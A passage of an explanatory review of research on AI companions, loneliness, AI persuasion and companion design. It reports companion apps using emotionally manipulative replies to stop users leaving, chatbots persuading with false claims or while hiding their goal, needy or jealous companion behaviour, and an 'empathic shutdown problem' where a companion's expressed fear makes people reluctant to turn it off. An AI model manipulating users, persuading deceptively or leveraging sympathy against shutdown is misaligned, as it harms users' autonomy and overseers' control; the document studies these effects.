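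Following the same people over time can help show whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or loneliness leads to chatbot use, because a cause has to come before its effect. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. Increased use of social chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn found some support for both directions, but they warn that their analyses were exploratory.

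Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship later and to disclose more. Initial use did not directly predict later well-being. But people who used it intensively at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that AI companions displace human company.

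Their design can't establish that order, because they measured later chatbot use, time with people and later well-being in the same survey. Someone who becomes depressed may withdraw from friends before turning to a chatbot. Also, nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't complete the second survey.

A divorce that researchers don't know about could increase both loneliness and chatbot use. Random assignment spreads such hidden causes evenly, on average, between groups. But researchers can only assign people to chat for a few minutes a day, not to fall in love with a chatbot, and the average volunteer may never have wanted a companion.

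### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that companions help with loneliness. In one study, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as interacting with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people felt less lonely after using a companion over a week. People also underestimated how much a companion would help.

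Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) looked for a longer-lasting effect in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*. They studied 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are short of friends. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI called Sam or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports that only those who texted a person became less lonely. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the drop as around 9 per cent. Sam did no better than the journal, although the researchers had designed the chatbot using findings about what makes relationships supportive.

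These results are compatible, because a person can feel better after each conversation and still be just as lonely after two weeks. Texting a fellow student may have helped because the student could become a friend.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 people either chat with an AI companion or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. The two groups did not differ significantly in social health or relationships. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). A trial of this size could miss a small effect, but the result counts against the idea that any regular contact with a companion soon damages people's social lives.

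### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues ran a much larger trial at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025). They asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT, using GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to one of nine groups, each combining a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

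In March 2025, researchers reported that people who used a chatbot with either of two voices ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than people who used text. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) revises that result and reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The original analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, but the type of chatbot affected how long people used it (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text). Someone who spends six minutes a day typing may differ from someone who spends six minutes a day talking, so the comparison partly undid the random assignment. This may explain why the early finding disappeared.

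Both versions report that heavier users were lonelier, socialised less, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum, so again, heavier use may not have caused these differences. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one for a month was better or worse than not using one.

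Few participants grew very attached. They used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and their average score for emotional dependence after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who trusted the chatbot more tended to be more dependent on it at the end of the study. However, Fang and colleagues measured trust only at the end, so trust may have led to dependence or the reverse.

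### Liking and wanting

Kirk, who also led the work on socioaffective alignment, tested with her colleagues whether a model's behaviour causes attachment. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure of an experience, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a person may keep wanting something that gives them less and less pleasure.

The researchers had to vary how strongly a model sought a relationship while changing little else. They used a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to some trait. If h is the list of numbers that represents this activity at some point in the model, and v is the direction for relationship-seeking, steering replaces h with

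h + λv.

Kirk and colleagues applied five settings of λ, between −1 and +1, to Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta. At λ = 0 the model behaves normally. Positive values made it joke, express feelings, talk about its supposed experiences and show an interest in the user, and negative values made it formal and distant. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to have a model with or without a memory of earlier conversations.

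In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the distant ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points, because people had come to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the distant ones more so. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful. Models are usually trained on raters' choices in brief comparisons, which probably overstate how much people will enjoy a relationship-seeking model after a month.

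Wanting the AI showed a different pattern. People with relationship-seeking models reported more sadness at the end of conversations (by 6 points) and more interest in future AI companionship (by 5.8 points). This sadness grew over the month, and faster with these models, though much of the growth came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less understood by the AI over the month. At the end, 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it.

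Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants into four groups by whether their liking and wanting had risen or fallen. They found that 23 per cent liked the AI less but wanted it more, and called this a sign of dependency formation, which is not a diagnosis of addiction. That percentage means little by itself, since random variation in the ratings would put about a quarter of people in each group. The randomised comparisons are more informative. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern with a warm model than with a distant one. The difference was about one in every 11 between people who discussed personal matters with a warm model and people who discussed politics with a distant one.

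The warm models improved people's mood by 2.5 points immediately after conversations but had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health after four weeks. People who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Kirk and colleagues think the people who discussed personal matters missed a benefit rather than being directly harmed. People who discussed politics daily ended the month in better emotional health than a separate group who had talked to the AI only once, while people who discussed personal matters did not. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

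Memory had little effect on most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it. This is surprising if continuity helps make a chatbot irreplaceable. A month of short conversations may be too little for memory to matter as it might over the nurse's year, or people may become attached to a warm manner more than to a shared history.

### Time with other people

Companions could reduce human contact by making it less enjoyable. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of that study, people with a sycophantic AI were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-world interactions. When people could choose a response style, most preferred the sycophantic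 one because it made them feel most understood, not because they thought its advice was better.

Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used a browser extension to block the services. Loneliness in the two-week group fell by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the one-day group, which would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also reported more face-to-face contact and social support, but their emotional state and broader well-being did not improve significantly.

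Most of these people did not use ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84 per cent of them, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2 per cent of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some said that during the two weeks they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked the AI. For example, if the nurse asks a colleague about notice periods, she may get a less reliable answer, but the two of them may also end up having lunch together. People can therefore lose human contact by relying on AI as a tool, even if they don't grow attached to it.

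There are reasons for caution. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who gave up AI for a fortnight may have expected to feel more sociable. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the others $5.71. About 26 per cent of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14 per cent of the two-week group, though the researchers adjusted for this and got similar results. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely, but its recorded ChatGPT use did not differ significantly from the others'. Its members may have kept up the contacts they had made. Zhao and colleagues also recruited only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably left out those most attached to it.

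A similar trial with established users of companion apps would test more directly whether companions deepen loneliness, but it would be harder to run because some of those users would find two weeks without their companion painful.

### Who seems to benefit

*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) reports interviews with people in romantic relationships with AI, most of whom thought the relationship had improved their well-being. They said their companions understood, validated and supported them. Some who were already in treatment used a companion between therapy sessions and found it helpful during emotional breakdowns. People who are unhappy with a companion are less likely to stay with it or volunteer for an interview, so these interviews can't show how often companions help. They are still good evidence that companions give people attention at any hour and freedom from embarrassment.

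The Character.AI survey also found that people who used chatbots intensely and found this meaningful, or felt proud of it, reported high well-being. *Relationships in the Age of AI*, a review, suggests that companions could also reduce social anxiety and let people practise social skills, though it presents these benefits as possibilities for research to test. They are plausible for someone who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot and then has it with a person.

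In the Character.AI survey, people with small social networks seemed to do worst. The worked example above shows why that correlation doesn't settle who benefits most, but given the correlation, nobody should assume that companions work best for the most isolated people. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), based on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI, proposes that the same system intensifies whatever emotional state a user brings to it. This would explain both the good and the bad reports, but the hypothesis comes from a small group and would be hard to refute without measuring users' emotional states beforehand.

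Chatbots that clinicians design for treatment have better evidence behind them. In 2025 researchers at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, with 210 adults who had depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, those who used it had improved more than those on a waiting list. But clinicians had helped build Therabot and monitored its messages during the trial. Companion apps have no such supervision, so the trial is weak evidence about their effects.

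### Adolescents and people in distress

The trials described so far recruited adults, and the youngest group were new university students. These trials can't show how companions affect a 14-year-old who is still learning how to handle quarrels, rejection and compromise with friends. A companion that always agrees and never gets tired could make it easier to avoid that learning, but it could also give a shy teenager somewhere to practise.

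Surveys partly support both views. Common Sense Media found that about a third of teenagers who used companions had discussed something serious with one instead of with a person. But 80 per cent of users spent more time with real friends than with companions. This suggests that most teenagers are not replacing their friends, but researchers know very little about the rest.

People in mental distress also talk to chatbots in large numbers. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. These estimates measure how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, not how many it has harmed or helped. Families have sued AI companies after the deaths of young users. Individual cases can reveal dangerous failures, but not how common such failures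 are.

There is also some evidence that companions help people. In a 2024 study of about 1,000 students who used Replika, 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The study had no comparison group and relied on users' own accounts, but those accounts should not be dismissed. A companion may also replace treatment. One man in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* stopped taking medication for anxiety and gave up therapy because his companion helped him to manage stress. He considered this an improvement and may have been right, but a companion, unlike a clinician, has no duty to notice if he becomes ill again.

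### When a companion changes or disappears

Early in 2023, Luka, the company behind Replika, stopped its companions from engaging in erotic roleplay. Users found that partners they had known for months or years now changed the subject or rejected them. Many wrote that their companion's personality was gone, and moderators of a Replika forum posted links to crisis services. Luka later restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

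In a 2024 study of the episode, De Freitas and other colleagues found that users who felt their companion was no longer the same individual tended to mourn it and value the new version less. Shutting down an app entirely can cause similar grief. Jaime Banks, a researcher at Syracuse University, surveyed users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down in September 2023. Some described the loss as the death of someone they loved, while others were fairly indifferent. Several tried to rebuild their companion on another service.

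Users of general-purpose chatbots can react the same way. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Some users complained that they had lost a useful tool, and others said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice, and said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. They included people who had built daily routines around it. GPT-4o had a record of flattery, so some users may have missed a warmth that also made its advice less reliable.

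*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists vulnerability to product closures and the lack of a natural end to the relationship among the features that could hurt users. Grief over a closure shows that the attachment was real to the user, but not that the relationship was bad for them, because people also grieve for things that made their lives better.

### What researchers and companies agree on

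In November 2025, Stanford University and Anthropic brought together researchers, campaigners and staff from companies including OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI. *AI Companions* (Hancock, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a report Stanford published the following September, sets out the results. Two of its seven authors worked at Anthropic.

The report treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so any sufficiently capable chatbot can produce the same benefits and risks as Replika. A central theme of the workshop was that companions should help people practise human relationships, not replace them. The report also says the features that make companions comforting can produce dependency, isolation and manipulation, and that their net effect remains an open question. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026) similarly finds growing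 evidence of a correlation with emotional harm but little evidence that establishes causation across whole populations.

Companies can easily agree that companions should support human relationships, but participants disagreed about what companies should forbid. They were divided over how far to restrict erotic roleplay for adults, how much emotional intimacy a companion should foster, and when protecting an adult becomes paternalism. The steering experiment suggests why intimacy is a difficult case. Enjoyment and attachment peaked at the same moderate setting, λ = 0.5, so a company that made its companion less warm to limit attachment would probably also make it less enjoyable. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already at about 0.28, and that models had become warmer each year.

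## Does trust make an AI system more persuasive?

People who grow attached to a companion may also come to believe it more readily. If the nurse has confided in a chatbot for a year and it then argues for the clinic, she might give its arguments the weight she would give a friend's. This would be trust-based influence, which depends on people's trust in the source as well as on what the message says. There is now very good evidence that AI systems can change people's minds, but it is much less clear how much of that effect depends on trust.

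### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, people rate how strongly they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, talk to an AI that argues for it, and then rate it again. A control group gives the same two ratings but talks to an AI about something unrelated. Researchers need this group because ratings can change just from answering a question twice. Suppose support rises from 50 to 64 among people who hear the arguments and from 50 to 52 in the control group. The persuasive effect is then 12 points, because support would have risen 2 points without the arguments.

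An average shift of 12 points could mean that everybody moved by 12, or that a quarter of people moved by 48 and the rest didn't move. Where people start also matters. Someone who moves from 45 to 57 has changed sides, while someone who moves from 20 to 32 is still an opponent. Some researchers therefore count how many people switch sides as well. They may also contact participants again weeks or months later to see how much of the change remains.

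### AI against human persuaders

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models. The model argued for an assigned side of one of 707 political issues. On average, the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of these conversations remained a month later.

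*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments. These covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who did not know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinions on ten British policies, compared with a control group, and how many points further the AI moved opinions.

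| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead comes from a separate experiment in which the AI did slightly better than its average.) Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to the different groups of humans.

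The best experts could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, they used a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims but were not significantly more persuasive.

The contest suited the AI in some ways. Everyone had to type, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting, so the humans couldn't use prepared answers. Canvassers and debaters usually speak, and they might do better in person.

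The last experiment compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The donations were real money, but people may be more willing to give away money they have just received from an experimenter.

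Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the opinion experiments, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. When people from the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they donated.

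### Facts, true or false

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it can supply. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques from political campaigning, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

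The contest with humans suggests the same thing. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction changed the length, speed and number of claims together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

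The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. In 2025, 62 per cent of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. Falsehood doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive in itself, since telling one to invent facts did not help, but it does little to make the model less persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people's impression that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). This fits the finding by Jones and colleagues that people kept following an adviser that was always wrong.

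The persuasive effect of information is hard to separate from the effect of trust. Nobody can check 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, so the listener has to take most of them on trust. A long list of facts would probably persuade her much less if she considered the source a liar.

Personalisation adds little to persuasion. In the 2025 experiments, giving the models information about a person's views, and in some cases their age, gender and politics, increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points. No method added more than a point. Other results conflict with this, partly because of how researchers designed the comparisons. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) describes work by Lin and colleagues in which personalisation appeared to be the most effective strategy in three experiments where every participant received it. In a fourth experiment,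 which included a group without personalisation, it made no significant difference. The investors in Rahman and colleagues' study did respond to tailored arguments, so the effect may depend on whether the subject is someone's own circumstances or national policy.

### Persuading people of true things

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked about 2,200 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect was still there two months later. It faded less than the political effects did, perhaps because the AI answered each person's own evidence on a question of fact.

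The participants explained their evidence for the theory before they rated how strongly they believed it. *Just the Facts* (2026), which tests variations on this experiment, notes that explaining a belief can itself expose gaps in it, so the starting score may depend on when people do the explaining. A control group that explains its beliefs in the same way mostly solves this problem. The larger worry is that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories, as Costello and other colleagues reported in a 2026 preprint.

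DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, studied more ordinary beliefs. They recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six views that mainstream academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. They instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful. Among people who had read nothing about ChatGPT's politics beforehand, agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, and 34.4 per cent abandoned it.

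### When people distrust the source

DiGiuseppe and Robison also told some participants that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Among people who saw this version, agreement with the mistaken view fell by only 0.86, and 22.1 per cent abandoned the view. The warning removed 28 per cent of the persuasion, so most of it remained even though people had reason to suspect the source. They also wrote more and argued back more, instead of ignoring what ChatGPT wrote.

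In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found a larger effect with 1,500 British adults. All of them talked to the same chatbot, which argued for a policy and was instructed not to reveal that it was trying to persuade them. It moved opinions by 12.6 points when people saw no notice and by 13.1 when a prominent label identified it as an AI. The label added little, since at least 98 per cent of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, including the one about hiding its goal, and their opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

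The instructions revealed whose aims the chatbot was serving but gave no information about its skill, so they were relevant to alignment trust rather than competence trust. They halved the chatbot's influence, though some of the drop may have come from people who didn't want to admit to being swayed after such a clear warning. The policies were also ones on which earlier participants had been easy to persuade.

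A source's purpose seems to matter more to its persuasiveness than whether it is a machine. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite an experiment by Boissin and colleagues in which conversations about conspiracy theories were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human.

### Warmth and the personal touch

If distrust makes an AI less persuasive, friendliness might make it more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues tested this with 407 people in Britain. The participants read about a fictional city, Harborview, that was planning a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. The participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts. An assistant running on GPT-5.4 then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and the participants decided again.

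Some people got a warm assistant that used greetings, praise and emojis. Others got one whose explanations used terms and analogies from their work, studies or hobbies. The remaining groups got an assistant with both features or neither. The assistant's arguments were the same for everyone.

The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding only warmth or only contextualisation made it less persuasive by about 7 points on the 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. An assistant with both was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature significantly changed how much people trusted the assistant or detectably changed their decisions. Between 54 and 60 per cent of those who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, whichever version they used.

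These results are better evidence that superficial warmth doesn't help than that it does harm. Warmth and contextualisation both changed the length and readability of the answers, and their separate effects were no longer significant once Yazan and colleagues accounted for this. Emojis may also look out of place in a discussion of flood budgets. The experiment had no group that decided again without talking to the assistant, so it can't show how many people would have changed their minds on reflection.

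Trust was linked to persuasion, but unexpectedly, the direction depended on the kind of trust. People who had more trust in the assistant's competence lost more confidence in the experts and were more likely to reject the budget. People with more emotional trust, meaning they felt comfortable and secure depending on the assistant, lost less confidence in the experts. Yazan and colleagues measured trust only after the decision, so people may have judged the assistant competent because it had already convinced them.

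Distrust could reduce persuasion even if extra warmth adds nothing. People may give a fluent chatbot most of the trust it needs from the start, as the high initial reliance in Jones and colleagues' experiments suggests. Trust could then fall much further than it could rise, at least within one conversation.

### Doubts about the real world

Sceptics have good reasons to think these experiments exaggerate how persuasive AI would be outside them. The researchers paid people to take part, and most people would not choose to spend 14 minutes arguing with a chatbot about policy. Hackenburg and colleagues make this point themselves, and add that the number of people a message reaches usually varies far more than how much it persuades each of them. If one person in 200 has a conversation that moves their opinion by 13 points, the average change across all 200 is 0.065 points. An advertisement seen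 by all 200 would have a larger average effect if it moved each person by 0.1 points.

The experiments also presented one side's arguments without a reply from the other. In an election campaign, the other side replies, perhaps with its own AI, and people hear from newspapers and relatives too. Given these other influences and the effect's fading over ten months, a single conversation in spring is unlikely to decide many votes in autumn.

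Another doubt is whether people's ratings on a scale have much to do with what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions. People counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. So AI can persuade people to act, though signing a petition takes little effort.

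The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signatures was 0.05. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight strategies for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Most of what researchers know about AI persuasion comes from opinion ratings, so it may be a poor guide to which systems would change behaviour.

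Votes and purchases are harder to study. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 61.2 per cent of people chose a sponsored product when a chatbot was promoting it, but they were using a simplified online shop and did not have to weigh the price as they would at home. None of the experiments described here recorded how people voted.

### One conversation with a stranger

The concern that participants were paid for their attention applies less to companions, whose users give it freely and often. The nurse has talked to her chatbot for far longer than any participant talked to a persuader. Nearly all the experiments use one conversation, or a few separate ones, with a system the person has no history with. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as a limitation and note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective.

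An experiment with an unfamiliar chatbot may understate how much a chatbot influences someone who has confided in it for a year. It may also overstate that influence, because over a year the person has time to notice the chatbot's mistakes or see that it keeps bringing up the same clinic. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* raises both possibilities for shoppers, whose trust might grow over repeated visits or turn into scepticism.

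Simple arithmetic does not settle it. Suppose that a conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40 per cent of the change remains a month later. If she has one such conversation a month and each adds another 10 points, the total just after a conversation settles at

10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points.

If she has a conversation every day and the effect fades at the same rate, the formula gives more than 300 points on a scale that stops at 100. Later conversations must therefore add less than the first, but nobody has measured how much less.

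In *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. As the days passed, people felt closer to the chatbot, found it more competent and became slightly more willing to take its advice, even when it remembered nothing from the day before. People felt no closer to versions that knew about their lives, and were at first less willing to take advice from them. The study didn't measure whether people changed their opinions. Closeness and willingness to take advice rose together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other, since people might also have been getting used to the task.

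*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) collected data that could help separate the two. In the study, 770 Italian adults talked to the same model about the same subject, such as climate change, once a week for four weeks. They rated their trust in language models before each conversation and how much it had changed their views afterwards. Researchers can use these ratings to see whether a rise in trust comes before a larger change of mind. But the study had no control group, and people aren't always good at judging how much their views have changed. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four conversations, and those who disliked talking to the model may have been more likely to drop out.

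The month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to testing whether people are persuaded by an AI they are attached to, because some participants discussed British politics every weekday with a warm or distant model. But its main outcomes were attachment and well-being, not political opinions. The participants most distressed at losing their AI were also the keenest to have an AI companion in future, and this link was stronger when the model had been warm. This is a correlation, and people who already liked the idea of a companion may have found losing the AI harder.

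## Can AI systems be built so that they do not exploit trust?

Developers need to know how a chatbot comes to exploit a user's trust before they can prevent it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* proposes a framework in which causes such as commercial incentives and training data give an AI companion certain traits, and those traits harm users, their relationships or society. The paper covers 18 traits, four of them in detail, and presents the links between causes, traits and harms as hypotheses for others to test.

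One standard counts someone as harmed if she is worse off than she would have been without the AI companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. Under this standard, a chatbot that helps a nurse sleep may still harm her if, with a better design, she would also have kept calling her sister. The standard is demanding, but it suits a question about design because critics have to describe the better system.

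### Needy companions and manipulative goodbyes

One of the paper's causal chains leads to "high attachment anxiety", meaning that a companion acts needy or jealous. It starts with a company that measures success by how long users stay. The underlying model can imitate jealous lovers because its training text presumably includes many examples of them. If acting hurt keeps users talking, training for engagement will make such replies more common. Users then avoid whatever seems to upset the companion, such as mentioning a date, and gradually see less of their friends.

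*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the app before announcing that it was leaving. The study collected 200 replies from each app. Among the 1,000 replies from five of the apps, 37.4 per cent used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The rate was 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness aid run by a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

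The researchers then had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and send a prewritten goodbye. The companion answered with either a neutral farewell or a manipulative reply like those found in the apps. People could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read similar exchanges from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

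| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

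The hint made people curious, and the forceful replies made some of them angry enough to argue, so they stayed for reasons other than enjoyment. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75 per cent of people repeated that they were leaving and 43 per cent replied politely.

The hint kept people longest without making them more eager to quit the app. A company that compared replies by time spent and cancellations would therefore choose it, even if nobody meant to manipulate anyone. In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't need a long relationship to work.

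The audit can't show what the companies intended. On three of the apps the researchers picked popular characters, and Character.ai has offered one called "possessive boyfriend", so users may have chosen some of the clinginess. Flourish differs from the other apps in more than its business model. The experiments measured only a minute or so of extra conversation. The claims that commercial incentives made these companions needy and that needy companions make people see less of their friends both remain hypotheses.

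### Relationships with no natural end

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* describes a second causal chain, which starts with the fact that software doesn't age. Friendships between people often fade when someone moves away or has children, but a relationship with a companion can go on indefinitely, and a company that sells subscriptions has little reason to build in an ending. Designers who release a new version every few months may never see what a relationship looks like after several years. With no built-in ending, a user who wants to stop has to end the relationship herself. If she feels responsible for the companion, she may keep paying for it and talking to it out of guilt.

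The evidence for this chain is mostly users' accounts. One Replika user wrote that they knew their companion was a program but worried about what would become of her if they could no longer write. Such accounts show that the guilt exists, but not how many users feel it or whether a planned ending would help.

The paper suggests that a companion could grow more independent over time or leave with a happy story. Some Tamagotchis, virtual pets for children, grew up, found a partner and moved out, which is harmless in a toy. An adult who already half believes that her companion has a life of its own might feel less guilty if it said it was leaving to explore the world, but this would confirm the belief that made her feel guilty, whereas an honest ending would have to tell her that nobody is leaving.

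### The empathic shutdown problem

People may also want to protect a companion that expresses fear or suffering. The ordinary shutdown problem in AI safety is whether an AI system will let people turn it off, while the empathic shutdown problem is whether people who feel for an AI companion will be willing to turn it off, even if they believe it is dangerous. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* compares their reluctance to families shielding a relative who has committed a crime.

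In a 2018 experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, people were more likely to leave a small robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being turned off, and they often gave compassion as their reason. But the robot was harmless, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have done with a dangerous one. OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o after users protested is at most a loose real-world parallel, since some users only wanted a useful tool back.

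The paper recommends that, by default, companions avoid expressing fear or suffering. It makes an exception for developers who believe their system has moral status, meaning that its own interests matter. If the system does have moral status, people would be justified in feeling somewhat protective of it, and training it to deny any distress might mislead them about something important.

### What developers tell their models

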